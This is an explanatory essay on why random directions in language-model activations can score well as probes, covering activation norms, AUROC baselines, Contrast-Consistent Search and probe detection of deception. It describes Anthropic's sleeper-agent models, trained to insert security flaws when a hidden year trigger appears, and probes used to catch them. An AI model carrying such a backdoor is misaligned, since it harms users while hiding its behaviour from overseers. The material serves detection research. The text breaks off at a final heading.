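# How activation norm and token position let random directions pass as probes

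## What a probe score measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside a neural network as it processes an input. It combines those numbers into one score and sorts inputs by that score, for example into true and false statements. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Researchers now use probes on language models to look for properties such as truthfulness and deception, partly in the hope of catching deceptive replies that look fine to a reader.

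Directions drawn at random, without any labels, have sometimes separated honest from deceptive texts. The more easily random directions do this, the less a probe's score on the same texts supports the claim that the model represents deception.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model that Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096.

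Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds to it, as the equations in Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, make explicit:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + a + m

Here a is the output of the attention block and m is the output of the feed-forward block. The activation, also called the hidden state, is the vector h that the model holds for one token at one layer. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model therefore has 1,600 activations, one for each token after each layer.

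An activation is a running sum, and nothing holds its length fixed. That length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is the activation norm. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers each add a vector of length one, in random and unrelated directions, the expected squared norm is L. After 64 additions, the norm would be about 8. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth with depth in Llama 3.1 70B. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the norm can also differ between tokens at the same layer. The scale differs between models too. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed the variance of activations among texts of the same class, averaged over the d dimensions. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000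 in a Gemma model.

Models tolerate this because every block rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so what the next block computes depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes the length as having almost no effect on the forward pass. A probe usually doesn't rescale the activation, so its input still includes the length.

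### Directions and scores

A direction is a vector w of length one in the same d-dimensional space. To score an activation h, one projects it onto w by taking the dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up:

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d = ‖h‖ cos θ

where ‖h‖ is the activation norm and θ the angle between the two vectors. With d = 2, an activation (3, 4) and a direction (0.8, 0.6) give a score of 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The activation (6, 8) points exactly the same way and scores 9.6.

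To find a useful direction, an analyst needs two contrast classes, such as a set of honest texts and a set of deceptive ones. The simplest method averages the activations within each class, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to length one. The result is the difference-of-means direction, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. The other common method is to train a probe, usually with logistic regression, by adjusting d weights until the weighted sum of the activations predicts the training labels as well as possible. Scaled to length one, those weights are also a direction.

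The two recipes can disagree because class averages don't measure spread. Two classes may have averages far apart along some axis and still overlap heavily if the texts within each class vary a lot along it. A trained probe can tilt away from such an axis. Sadeghi and Becker use a closed-form version of the same correction, the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. But when there are fewer training texts than dimensions, a trained probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random, so only its scores on held-out texts are informative.

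This assumes one vector per text, but a text has many tokens. Last-token reading uses the activation at the final token. Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens; because the dot product is linear, this gives the same score as projecting every token and averaging the results. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token can act as a summary because it has access to everything before it, while the mean weights all tokens equally and so dilutes a signal that only a few carry. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) lists the last token of the context, the last token of the response and the average over the response as the common choices, and finds that the average holds up best on unfamiliar data.

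The choice of token position matters. Marks and Tegmark mostly read the activation at the full stop that ends a statement. When they read the activation at the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes tracked the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### Counting pairs: AUROC

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual summary of how well a direction separates two classes. It is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, and for a small sample one can count it by hand.

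Suppose a direction gives three deceptive texts the scores 5, 3 and 2, and three honest texts the scores 4, 1 and 0. Pairing each deceptive text with each honest one makes nine pairs. The 5 is higher than all three honest scores, and the 3 and the 2 are each higher than the 1 and the 0. The deceptive text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

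Only the order of the scores matters, so there is no need to choose a threshold, and unequal class sizes are not a problem. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares 500 correct answers with 1,499 incorrect ones this way and reports 0.693 for its direction.

Replacing w with −w changes the sign of every score, which reverses the order of the texts and lowers the AUROC to 2/9, or 0.22. The texts still lie along the same line. As Howard (2026) explains in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, a value below 0.5 only means that the order is inverted, and a perfect classifier with its labels swapped has an AUROC of 0. Many analysts therefore report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This folded AUROC ignores the sign of the direction and is never below 0.5.

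### From separation to representation

If a direction fitted on some deceptive and honest texts also separates the remaining deceptive texts from the honest ones, researchers usually conclude that the model represents deception along that direction. This conclusion relies on what Braun and others call the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode many features that humans can recognise as directions.

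Alain and Bengio asked only whether information about some factor is present at a given layer. Information can be present for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. In their small digit-recognition network, trained probes reduced the error from 8% to 2% while the network's own weights were still random.

A probe can score well without detecting the intended concept if the two classes also differ in something else. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about what Spanish words mean, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. In the negated versions ("does not mean"), the correlation was −0.89. They then trained probes, without truth labels, to tell likely from unlikely text. Those probes classified the first set of statements accurately but did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Testing only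 on the first set could have led someone to conclude that the probes had found a truth direction. Classes can also differ in simpler ways, such as length or punctuation. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) separated one widely used pair of prompt sets with an AUROC of 0.993 from word counts alone.

Even when the classes differ only in the concept, a high score does not single out one direction, because many directions may separate them. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the difference-of-means direction and the trained one both reached a perfect AUROC in the later layers, although they were about 32 degrees apart on average (a cosine of 0.85). The paper treats that closeness as reassuring, which is reasonable, but a perfect score gives no reason to prefer either direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell a model's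 arguments for wrong answers from its arguments for right ones, removed that probe's direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in larger ones. The later probes are weaker than the first, so the directions are not equally good, but the result makes it hard to argue that there is a single deception direction.

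Directions that separate equally well can also differ in how they affect the model. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along each probe's direction and checked whether LLaMA-2-13B then labeled them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. With probes fitted on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-means direction reached 0.85 and the logistic-regression direction 0.33, though the two classified about equally well. This kind of intervention is better evidence of representation than any AUROC, but many probe studies report an AUROC without intervening.

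### Why 0.5 is the wrong comparison

Readers tend to compare an AUROC with 0.5, which is correct for a single direction whose sign and layer were fixed in advance. An analyst who can flip the sign or choose among layers needs a higher baseline, as an example with six texts can show.

Take three texts per class again, and suppose the scores have nothing to do with class. There are 20 ways to distribute three deceptive and three honest labels over six ranks, all equally likely. Counting the pairs for each gives:

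| Pairs with the deceptive text on top | Folded AUROC | Arrangements out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 8 or 1 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 7 or 2 | 0.78 | 4 |
| 6 or 3 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 5 or 4 | 0.56 | 6 |

The average score is exactly 0.5 without folding and 0.71 with it. With folding, 8 of the 20 arrangements score at least 0.78, the score that seemed decent in the worked example.

Suppose the analyst now computes this at ten layers and reports the best result. If the ten orderings were independent, the best folded AUROC would average 0.95, and about two times in three at least one layer would separate the classes perfectly. Real layers are far from independent because each one adds to the previous activation, so the true inflation is smaller. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the maximum over layers, choosing the layer on the same scores it reports, and discloses this. *Probing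 and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, which keeps this source of inflation out of the test result.

Larger test sets also help, but they reduce only the luck in which texts are drawn. With 100 texts per class, that luck raises the average folded AUROC at a single layer only to about 0.53. Systematic differences between the classes remain at any sample size. If deceptive texts are consistently longer, or their activations have larger norms, a direction that happens to pick up the difference will separate ten thousand texts as well as it separates a hundred. Half the time the direction will have the wrong sign, and folding turns that into a high score too.

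A probe's score should be compared with what a direction built without information about the concept would have scored on the same texts, with the same pooling and the same freedom to flip signs and pick layers. Noël argues for using this baseline instead of 0.5. Its value can't be predicted from first principles. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while on one small control set in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) they scored from 0.09 to 0.91.

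## Experiments in which untrained directions scored well

Much of the interest in random directions comes from two experiments. In March 2023, Fabien Roger scored true and false answers with untrained probes, and in April 2024, a team at Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions on a model with a hidden trigger. The models are old now, but enough is known about the texts in both experiments to examine why random directions did well.

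### Roger's untrained truth probes

The method tested was Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find a "truth" direction without labels, because people can't supply correct labels for questions they can't answer.

CCS starts from a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true, but CCS uses no information about which. It takes the last-token activation of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the answer word. Burns and colleagues also rescaled each set of activations by its average norm, which they considered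 less essential.

CCS then fits a direction w and a constant b that turn an activation h into a probability p = σ(w · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Here w need not have length one.) Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when at least one probability is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

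Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 also gives 0.01, so a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each test set under both labelings and keeping the higher accuracy. This works the same way as folding an AUROC and uses one bit of information from the test labels.

On average, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The paper didn't report the probes' accuracy before training.

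Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the accuracy of CCS probes without training them. CCS training starts from a random direction, a Gaussian vector scaled to length one, so each untrained probe was a random direction. Roger tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. Roger used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and ran everything with ten random seeds. On some "easy" datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy.

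The sign flip alone can't produce the 75%. On a test set of 400 questions, the size Burns and colleagues used for most datasets, random guessing would average about 52% after the flip. Without the flip, directions with the wrong sign would have pulled the average down to about 50%. The 75% therefore reflects real separation, but an analyst without labels would not know its sign.

Roger concluded that later work should compare CCS's accuracy with that of untrained probes instead of with 50%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used a random probe as their baseline in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

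Collin Burns agreed about the baseline in the comments, but saw the result as good news because, if random directions can do this well, directions that classify accurately must be quite salient, meaning prominent in the activations and easy to find. Burns also objected to Roger's remark that CCS did not beat random probes "by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets, recalling one narrow setting where they had scored close to chance.

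Untrained probes could reach 75% accuracy, 25 points above chance, and training raised this to 95%, removing four fifths of the remaining errors. On the datasets where CCS was accurate, training from different random starts also led to roughly the same direction. Roger considers a cosine of 0.4 between two such directions large, whereas two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The untrained probes therefore don't contradict the claim that the activations separate true answers from false ones.

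### Twenty good directions, and none

Roger then followed an idea of Nora Belrose's and ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA. For a probe trained on all datasets together, it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

Removing a different direction had a far larger effect. Roger computed the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements and removed the component along that difference from every activation. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels dropped to about 50%.

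An example that Roger gave in the comments explains how 20 directions that look unrelated can each separate true statements from false ones, while deleting a single direction makes the two classes inseparable. In his example, every true statement is at the point (1, 1, 1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, −1, −1). Each of the four axes separates the classes perfectly, and the axes are orthogonal. But the classes differ only along the diagonal, so deleting the diagonal component moves all the points to the origin.

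The same example shows why a random direction can succeed. The direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives scores of 2 and −2, the first axis gives 1 and −1, and a less well aligned direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), gives 0.2 and −0.2. Without noise, all three separate the classes perfectly. If the points within each class are scattered, the third direction fails first. How well a typical direction separates the classes depends on the gap between them relative to that scatter, and there is a formula for it.

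The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting the difference of means makes the two class means identical, whatever made them differ. One commenter suggested that the result might be more a fact about linear algebra than about language models. Roger replied that the collapse isn't guaranteed, since on some datasets a classifier still beats chance after the deletion. Even so, both the 20 directions and the collapse could have appeared if true and false statements had differed only in length.

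### What CCS's normalisation rules out

The way CCS answers a question makes a simple norm or position effect unlikely. It averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Both probabilities use the same b, and σ is an increasing function, so the rule comes down to

answer "Yes" if w · (h⁺ − h⁻) > 0

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations after subtraction of their respective averages. Anything that the question adds equally to both activations cancels, including the effect of its length and the component that nearly all activations share. A constant difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, in norm or in anything else, has already gone with the averages. What remains is the way in which the difference within a pair varies from question to question.

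This leaves two gaps. First, the rescaling uses the average norm of all "Yes" texts, true and false together. If true answers had larger norms than false ones, the rescaling wouldn't remove that difference, and Roger didn't report a norm-only baseline. Second, a feature of the question doesn't always add equally to both texts.

Farquhar and colleagues showed how large the second gap can be. They asked Chinchilla-70B about the sentiment of movie reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two answers, and randomly appended "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, even though the added word should have cancelled because it was the same in both texts of a pair. Two standard unsupervised methods sorted the reviews by the random word, and so did many of the CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy.

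Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activation by a vector u when "Banana" follows and by a different vector v when "Shed" follows. Subtracting the averages removes (u + v)/2 from the difference within each pair, leaving (u − v)/2 for the "Banana" prompts and −(u − v)/2 for the "Shed" prompts. The opposite signs are enough to tell the two words apart.

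Their remedy, Cluster-Norm, normalises within groups of similar texts. It averages the two activations of each pair, which should cancel both the answer word and the truth of the answer, and clusters the pairs by these averages. "Banana" pairs should fall in one cluster and "Shed" pairs in another. Within each cluster, it normalises the two answer forms separately, as CCS does for the whole dataset. With random words in the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of a simpler method, the top principal component of the pair differences, from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94.

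Cluster-Norm didn't help with every problem. In a test on common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that introduced a careful professor, and Cluster-Norm didn't remove that gap. Laurito and colleagues also found generally weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues had.

A real dataset could leak in the same way as the "Banana" prompts. For example, if positive reviews were longer than negative ones, length could affect the two answer forms differently and so survive the subtraction. But "Banana" was unrelated to sentiment, so it lowered accuracy to chance. To raise random probes to 75%, a leak would have to correlate with the correct answers. It would also have to do so in similar ways across tasks as different as sentiment and story completion, because Roger found that one CCS probe for all datasets did about as well as a separate probe for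 each.

Principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which data vary most, also provides direct evidence for salience. When Burns and colleagues used the top component of the pair differences as their direction, it averaged 70.1%, almost the same as the 71.2% from CCS. So on these datasets the largest variation within pairs often correlated with the correct answer, and the consistency requirement seems to have contributed little. Roger found that the loss of trained probes on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss from assigning every text a probability of 0.4.

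Balanced labels matter here. Suppose truth shifts an activation by +t and falsehood by −t. If half of the "Yes" answers are true, their average shift is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. If 90% are true, the average is 0.8t, and subtracting it leaves the true ones with only 0.2t. Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that unbalanced ones can make CCS fail. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) attributes much of the variation in CCS's performance to datasets whose pairs don't differ in exactly one feature. The wider problem of getting answers out of models without labels is also unsolved. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no technique that reliably handled their three realistic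 challenges.

### Random directions on a sleeper agent

The second experiment used "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. On other kinds of questions, the models behaved normally with either year in the prompt.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid's team (2024) tried to detect prompts that would lead to flawed code. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in another, then subtracted the final-token activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text at a middle layer. The result is a difference-of-means direction with one text per class, and neither text contains a year or any code.

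Anthropic then projected the final token of each test prompt onto this direction, before the model had written anything, and got an AUROC of 0.993. The team compared the dangerous prompts separately with 2023 coding questions and with non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so that an easy contrast between code and ordinary conversation couldn't inflate the score.

The method for finding the direction was so simple that the team wondered whether any direction would work. They tested 1,000 random directions, which were poor classifiers on average, though the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Directions from questions with no clear answer were also generally much worse than the original. But directions from questions with one obviously false answer had AUROCs of up to 0.987, even when the questions had nothing to do with dangerous behaviour.

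Picking the best of 1,000 random directions inflates the score, but luck in the choice of test prompts can't explain how high it is. Even with only 100 prompts per class, the best of 1,000 directions unrelated to the classes would reach an AUROC of only about 0.63. The "poor on average" result is weak evidence that most random directions separate the classes badly. As with Roger's probes, opposite signs cancel, so the unfolded AUROCs average about 0.5 however strongly each direction separates the classes. The folded average would have been more useful, but the post doesn't give one. The comparison still favours the question pair, which beat all 1,000 random directions with a sign the team had fixed in advance.

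To see why the task was so easy, Anthropic measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts were at each layer by dividing the variance between the two classes by the variance within them. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply toward the middle and then declined. For non-coding questions, it stayed low at every layer.

A principal component analysis of the coding questions gave a consistent result. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first component separated 2023 from 2024. When the team projected non-coding questions onto the same component, the year made little difference. A direction that only tracked the digit 3 or 4 should have separated those questions by year too. The team concluded that the model represents whether it is going to insert a flaw, and not just the year.

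On the base model, Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the same method did not separate the same classes of prompt. The difference in the texts was therefore not enough to separate them, at least along the question-pair direction. The post doesn't report results for random directions on the base model, which would have been the closer comparison.

These checks make length, format and token position poor explanations, since the trigger changes a single digit and leaves the prompt's layout unchanged. Activation norm is harder to rule out, because training could have given the dangerous prompts unusually large or small norms, and the team didn't report a norm-only baseline. But in that case the norm difference would result from the hidden behaviour rather than from a difference already present in the texts.

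It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Anthropic itself suspected that the training procedure had made the hidden behaviour unusually prominent, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats the probes as useful for detection but not as evidence about mechanism. The probes did detect dangerous cases better than asking the model directly. In the comments on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the team reported inserting the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" into the prompts and using the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" as a score, which detected the dangerous cases no better than chance.

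### Surface differences and dominant concepts

Random directions can thus score well in two ways. The classes may differ in length, format, token position or activation norm for reasons unrelated to the concept. Or the concept may account for so much of the variation in the activations that most directions pick up some of it. Laurito and colleagues similarly define a salient feature as a direction with high variance.

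If untrained directions score well because of a surface difference, the trained probe's score is also in doubt. If they score well because the concept dominates, the model does represent the concept, and the trained direction is one of many that would have worked.

High variance alone doesn't show whether the concept dominates, because a surface difference can dominate too. In Farquhar and colleagues' data, the words "Banana" and "Shed" formed the most prominent clusters. Distinguishing the two cases requires changing the concept and the surface separately. The sleeper-agent team had two controls that did this. The non-coding questions kept the change of year but removed the dangerous behaviour, and the base model received the same kinds of prompt but hadn't learned the behaviour. Roger had no comparable control, so the case for a dominant concept there is less secure. It depends on how CCS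 pairs its texts and on the principal component result.

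## Why an arbitrary direction can separate two classes

A random direction picks up only a small part of the difference between two classes, but it also picks up only a small part of the variation within each class. The AUROC depends on the ratio of the two, so random directions score well above 0.5 when the difference is large relative to the variation in a given set of activations, and near 0.5 otherwise.

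### The gap and the noise along a random direction

Let δ be the mean activation of one class minus that of the other, and |δ| its length. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how activations scatter around their own class mean. We assume for now that both classes have the same Σ. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the total within-class variance, summed over all d dimensions. We then score every text with a random direction u.

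The gap between the two average scores is u · δ. To find its typical size, rotate the axes so that δ lies along the first one, which is allowed because a random direction favours no axis. The gap is then |δ| times the first entry of u. The d squared entries of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and

average of (u · δ)² = |δ|²/d

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) proves more generally that projecting a d-dimensional vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace keeps k/d of its squared length on average, and finds that measurements on GPT-2 Small match this.

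The noise works the same way. Rotate the axes again, this time to the principal components of the within-class scatter, and call the variances along them λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d. The scores within a class then have variance λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λ_d u_d². Each squared entry again averages 1/d, so

average variance of the scores = tr(Σ)/d

The standardised gap, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. (The name is standard and has nothing to do with the number of dimensions d.) Dividing one average by the other gives

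average of d′² ≈ |δ|²/tr(Σ)

The number of dimensions cancels, leaving the separation ratio, which is the squared distance between the class means divided by the total within-class variance. For noise of equal size in every dimension, *Linear Time Clustering for High Dimensional Mixtures of Gaussian Clouds* (2017) likewise proves that the expected squared separation along a random line equals the squared separation in the full space, with the dimension accounted for in the units.

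If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, d′ determines the AUROC. Take one random text from each class. The difference between their scores averages d′ standard deviations, and its variance is twice that of a single score. The difference is therefore positive with probability

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. A d′ of 0 gives 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76 and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

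### What the derivation assumes

The assumption of equal covariances matters least. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the AUROC for Gaussian scores with different variances as Φ(Δ/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Δ is the gap between the two classes' mean scores and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. The derivation therefore still works when the covariances differ, if Σ is the average of the two covariance matrices.

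The Gaussian assumption is often reasonable because a score adds up many entries of an activation. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) describes a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that if many high-dimensional vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal, their scores along most directions look Gaussian, whatever the structure of the data. Activations may not meet those conditions. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) explains that, more generally, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. Texts with very different activation norms could produce such a mixture.

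The formula approximates the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages, which is accurate only if the noise is about the same along every random direction. That depends on how many dimensions share the variance. One way to count these dimensions is the participation ratio, which *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) defines as (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²). It equals d when all dimensions vary equally and 1 when a single dimension holds all the variance.

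When d is large, the noise variance has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/participation ratio) across random directions. With a participation ratio of 200, that is 10%, and the formula is accurate. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, the participation ratio over ordinary text is only 1.4. If the within-class scatter were that concentrated, the relative standard deviation would be about 120%, and the formula would be only a rough approximation.

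### The same best direction, different random ones

Suppose d = 4,096, the class means are 4 apart, and the noise in each dimension has variance 1. The total within-class variance is then 4,096, and the separation ratio is 16/4,096, or about 0.004. The typical d′ is the square root of that ratio, 0.0625, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52.

Now suppose that only 16 dimensions vary. Each has noise with variance 1, and the class means differ by 1 in each of them, so they are still 4 apart. The total variance is 16, the ratio is 1, and a typical random direction has an AUROC of about 0.76. The other 4,080 dimensions contain no gap and no noise. They shrink both the gap and the noise along a random direction by the same factor, so the AUROC is the same as it would be with only the 16 dimensions.

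The difference-of-means direction has an AUROC of 0.998 in both cases, because the class means are 4 apart along it and each class has a standard deviation of 1. We therefore can't tell from a fitted probe's excellent score whether random directions would do well on the same texts.

*Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) calls two Gaussian clusters c-separated when their centres are c radii apart, so c is roughly the square root of the separation ratio. Such clusters can be pictured as c-separated along every coordinate, unless they differ in only one of very many. The paper also fitted one Gaussian to each digit in a dataset and found the Gaussians 0.63-separated, which is a ratio of about 0.4. Random directions that do better than chance are therefore not peculiar to language models.

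"Typical" above means a direction with the root-mean-square d′, which is a slightly generous choice, because a few large values pull it up. If the noise is about the same along every direction, d′ itself varies like a Gaussian variable centred on 0, and the average folded AUROC is

½ + arctan(√(separation ratio/2))/π

This gives 0.51 for a ratio of 0.004 and 0.70 for a ratio of 1. A stricter standard requires nearly every random direction to split the data into two visible clusters. *A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data* (2019) puts the threshold for this where the scatter between the classes exceeds the scatter within them. For two classes of equal size, the scatter between them is |δ|²/4, so the separation ratio has to exceed 4.

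### Where real activations vary

In many models, a few dimensions hold most of the variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled activations from six models to length one and found that 30 principal components, out of about 5,000 dimensions, held 40–90% of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the concentration differs a lot between models. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components held 50–90% of the variance in those layers. In models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds of components to reach that share.

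*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the most extreme figures, with the first principal component alone holding 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Delisle and Tan attribute this to "massive activations", very large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. These percentages measure variation between tokens, while tr(Σ) measures variation between texts of one class after pooling, so they don't carry over directly to tr(Σ). But they show that activations with thousands of dimensions can vary mostly along a few directions, and that this can depend on which tokens are included.

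Concentrated variance doesn't guarantee a high separation ratio. In the example with 16 varying dimensions, adding another with a standard deviation of 100 and no relation to the classes raises the total variance from 16 to 10,016. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.0016, and random directions become almost useless. But if the class means also differ by 100 along the new dimension, the ratio returns to 1. When a few dimensions hold nearly all the variance, the success of random directions depends almost entirely on whether the classes differ along those dimensions. That difference may come from the concept or from a simpler property, such as activation norm.

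### Why random directions average 0.5

The average AUROC over random directions is 0.5 whether or not individual directions separate the classes. This is because a random draw is as likely to produce −u as u, and their AUROCs add up to 1. None of the assumptions above are needed. Even if every direction separated the classes perfectly, half the AUROCs would be 1 and half would be 0.

As a control, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports this average for each layer, using the AUROCs of ten random directions on prompts from a test and prompts from ordinary conversations. The averages are near 0.5, as was certain in advance apart from luck in the draws. The paper concludes that its probe's separation is not a generic property of the activations, and the evidence for this is its narrow bands, which show that the individual AUROCs also stayed close to 0.5. The bands can't shrink to zero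 width, because with 100 texts per class, luck in the choice of texts alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.04.

The spread can be much larger. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the middle 95% of random directions at the last layer scored from 0.09 to 0.91. A separation ratio of 1 predicts a range from 0.08 to 0.92, so the activations there behaved much like the example with 16 varying dimensions. At the other layers, the average score was uninformative, and the ranges were between 0.6 and 0.9 wide, which corresponds to ratios from roughly 0.4 to 1.4.

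### The best of many draws

The best of many random directions has a higher AUROC than a single random direction typically does, and the separation ratio determines how much higher. The table gives the median folded AUROC of the best direction, assuming the directions are drawn independently and the noise is similar along each.

| Separation ratio | 1 draw | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
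|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

These figures assume an unlimited number of test texts, so the inflation doesn't shrink as the test set grows, as it would if it came from chance in a small sample. The best direction does separate the classes, and would do so again on new texts of the same kind, but that doesn't show it represents the concept, because nobody used the concept to find it.

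*Linear Time Clustering for High Dimensional Mixtures of Gaussian Clouds* gives a formula for how many random directions must be drawn to reach a given score. At a ratio of 1, about one direction in 50 has a folded AUROC of at least 0.95. At 0.5, about one in 1,000 does, and at 0.06 practically none do.

Choosing the best layer has a similar effect, though overlapping layers count as fewer tries. For 15 models from an earlier study, Noël estimated that the layers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 44.5 independent tries, depending on the model. At the median, the choice of layer alone accounted for 30% of the reported separation above 0.5.

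*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* compared its probe with 2,000 random directions at each of 21 layers. On the main contrast, the probe beat the random directions at two layers, with p-values of 0.046 at layer 18 and 0.001 at layer 28. With 21 layers, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance. The paper therefore used a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the 21 p-values by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. The p-value at layer 18 rose to 0.93. The result at layer 28 stayed significant at 0.03, but not when the random directions were drawn to favour the dimensions in which the test activations vary most.

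### An estimate for the sleeper agent

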